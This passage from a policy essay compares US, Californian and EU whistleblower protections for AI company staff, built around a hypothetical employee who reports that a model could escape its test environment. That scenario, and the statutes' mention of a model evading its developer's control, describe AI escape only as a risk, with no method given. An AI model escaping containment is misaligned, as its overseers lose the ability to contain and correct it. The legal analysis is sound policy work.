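In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller bill drawn from the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) adds that it would require incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors promoted it for those features, not as a whistleblower law.

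None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In July, S. 1792 was still with the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids them to retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts or policies that prevent such a report. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. Leila chose CAISI, which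 should count as a federal authority.

Leila's main obstacle is her job, because SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth, who worked on the security test, probably qualifies. Leila could argue that keeping a model inside its test environment is a way of managing such a risk, but the company would say she works in computer maintenance.

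The catastrophic-risk threshold may exclude Leila too. It requires a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise as much narrower than the federal danger standard. The statute lists a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe might happen, so it covers the kind of danger she fears. But if she expected the escaped model to do $40 million of damage to other companies, that would be only one twenty-fifth of the financial threshold.

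SB 53 also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. A covered employee who sues successfully can recover her legal fees, but the law provides no whistleblower awards.

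*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An earlier version had included contractors and unpaid advisers. Many outside testers are contractors, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to see problems in a model.

Defenders of the final version can answer that Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects employees in any job who report lawbreaking, and that SB 53 creates new violations for them to report. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. A frontier developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, a rule that resembles Rule 10b-5 but applies even when no investors are involved.

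This works well for some employees. If the company's framework promised that no model would run in a test environment with a known leak, Leila could report a breach of state law and rely on section 1102.5, even if she did not fear that the breach could cause 50 deaths. But it doesn't help contractors or employees whose companies have promised very little. A developer can reduce what its staff might report by writing a vaguer framework that is harder to breach.

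The House draft could override some of these state rules. It would not affect state laws of general application, so section 1102.5 would remain in force. SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to AI developers, and a company could argue that those rules regulate the development of models. California would reply that they regulate how an employer treats its staff. The duty to follow a safety framework would be harder to defend, because the draft's definition of development includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

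From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual report with anonymised information about the whistleblower reports that covered employees have sent. This should start to provide evidence of how employees use the law.

### Europe's rules for breaches of the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many European laws. Since 2 August 2026, those laws have included the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models supplied in Europe. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025, before this protection began.

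The directive covers more people than any of the American proposals. It protects employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues who help them report. To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it had other reasons. She may also go public in some circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time. The directive does not require states to pay awards.

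The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches, as most American laws do, but it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice for those providers lists loss of control as one of these risks. A company that fails to address such a risk may therefore be breaking EU law even if it breaks no American law.

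The directive doesn't protect Leila because she wrote to an American agency, and it protects reports to European authorities. Even if she wrote to the AI Office from San Francisco, she would have to find a court willing to apply a European country's employment law to her dismissal. A colleague in the company's Dublin office would be in a much better position.

### What the companies promise their staff

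OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy after the 2024 dispute over its departure agreements. The policy gives employees an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

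Anthropic had a smaller dispute over its own severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some agreements were unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed a non-disparagement clause. He wrote that they could, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

That October, Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. If an agreement did contain a non-disparagement clause, the signer could disclose that the clause existed. The commitment covers only safety concerns, so a clause could still forbid a former employee from calling the company a bad employer. She also still has a duty of confidentiality, which may cover the facts that make her safety concern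 convincing.

The published codes of conduct of Google and its parent, Alphabet, cover Google DeepMind's staff and forbid retaliation against people who report possible breaches of the law or company policy. Meta's code has a similar rule. As listed companies, Alphabet and Meta must also accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing, but that requirement doesn't cover dangers such as a model that might escape.

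xAI wrote in its August 2025 risk management framework that employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It fired Devin Kim the next month, but even on his own account the promise would not have covered him, because he had warned only people inside the company.

Staff can enforce little of this directly. The most useful promise is a written release from a contract term, because a former employee can show it to a judge if the company sues her. A policy against retaliation is weaker because, although courts sometimes treat a policy as part of the employment contract, companies often state that their policies are not contracts. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could withdraw a job-security policy with no end date after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice. A promise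 to let staff contact the government adds less than it seems to, since Rule 21F-17 and section 1102.5 already require much of it.

If a large developer makes a commitment about staff reports in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 and then breaks it, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Employees can't bring that case themselves, but they can report the breach and claim protection for doing so.

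### Vague standards, leaks and cost

Coons argues that technology companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do (Senator Coons's office (2025)). Frances Haugen's case supports him, because Facebook had surveys that nobody outside the company could have run. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that existing laws are too weak and Congress must step in.

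Supporters can also cite precedent. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill among sector-specific laws, including those for nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines. These examples show that dangerous industries can operate under whistleblower laws. They offer less support for the danger standard, because the nuclear and airline laws mainly protect reports about breaches of detailed safety rules, and AI has few such rules. Railway law is a closer precedent because it protects workers who report a hazardous safety condition in good faith.

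Employers can fairly object that the standard is vague. Engineers disagree about how dangerous AI models are, and two of them could look at Leila's records and reach opposite conclusions. Requiring a reasonable belief excludes wild claims but not honest mistakes. A law that encourages early warnings has to protect some mistaken ones, and federal agencies have worked under the same standard for decades. But a private company has more to lose than an agency if an official delays its product because of a mistaken warning.

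The bill's breadth is a more serious problem. S. 1792 defines AI to include most software that learns from data, with an exception for common products such as word processors and map applications. It sets no minimum size for an employer. A dentist whose receptionist complained that the X-ray software was missing tumours would have to consider the bill before firing her. Patients might benefit from that, but thousands of businesses that have never trained a model would face legal costs. SB 53 limits these costs by covering only frontier developers, but it also excludes most of their staff. Congress could limit its bill to frontier developers without adding that exclusion.

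The bill could also make it riskier to dismiss poor performers on safety teams. Testers report dangers to their managers as part of their normal work, and the bill would protect each of those reports. A company that dismissed a poor tester could therefore face a claim based on almost anything she had written. She would have to show that a report contributed to her dismissal, but the company would need good records of her performance to defend itself.

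The risk of leaks gives AI developers their strongest reason to object to S. 1792. A report about a security lapse may explain how to steal a model, and the bill would let an employee send that report to any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they protect secrets. The bill protects only lawful acts, so it wouldn't protect an employee who broke into a restricted system to collect evidence. But it doesn't require employees to choose a recipient who can store the evidence safely.

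The bill leaves a risk for the employee too, because it doesn't extend the federal trade-secret immunity to reports of dangers that break no law. If Leila enclosed the test records with her letter, her employer could still sue her for disclosing a trade secret, and she would have to argue that the lawsuit was retaliation. Congress could deal with both risks by extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific danger, as long as the employee sends confidential technical details to an office equipped to protect them.
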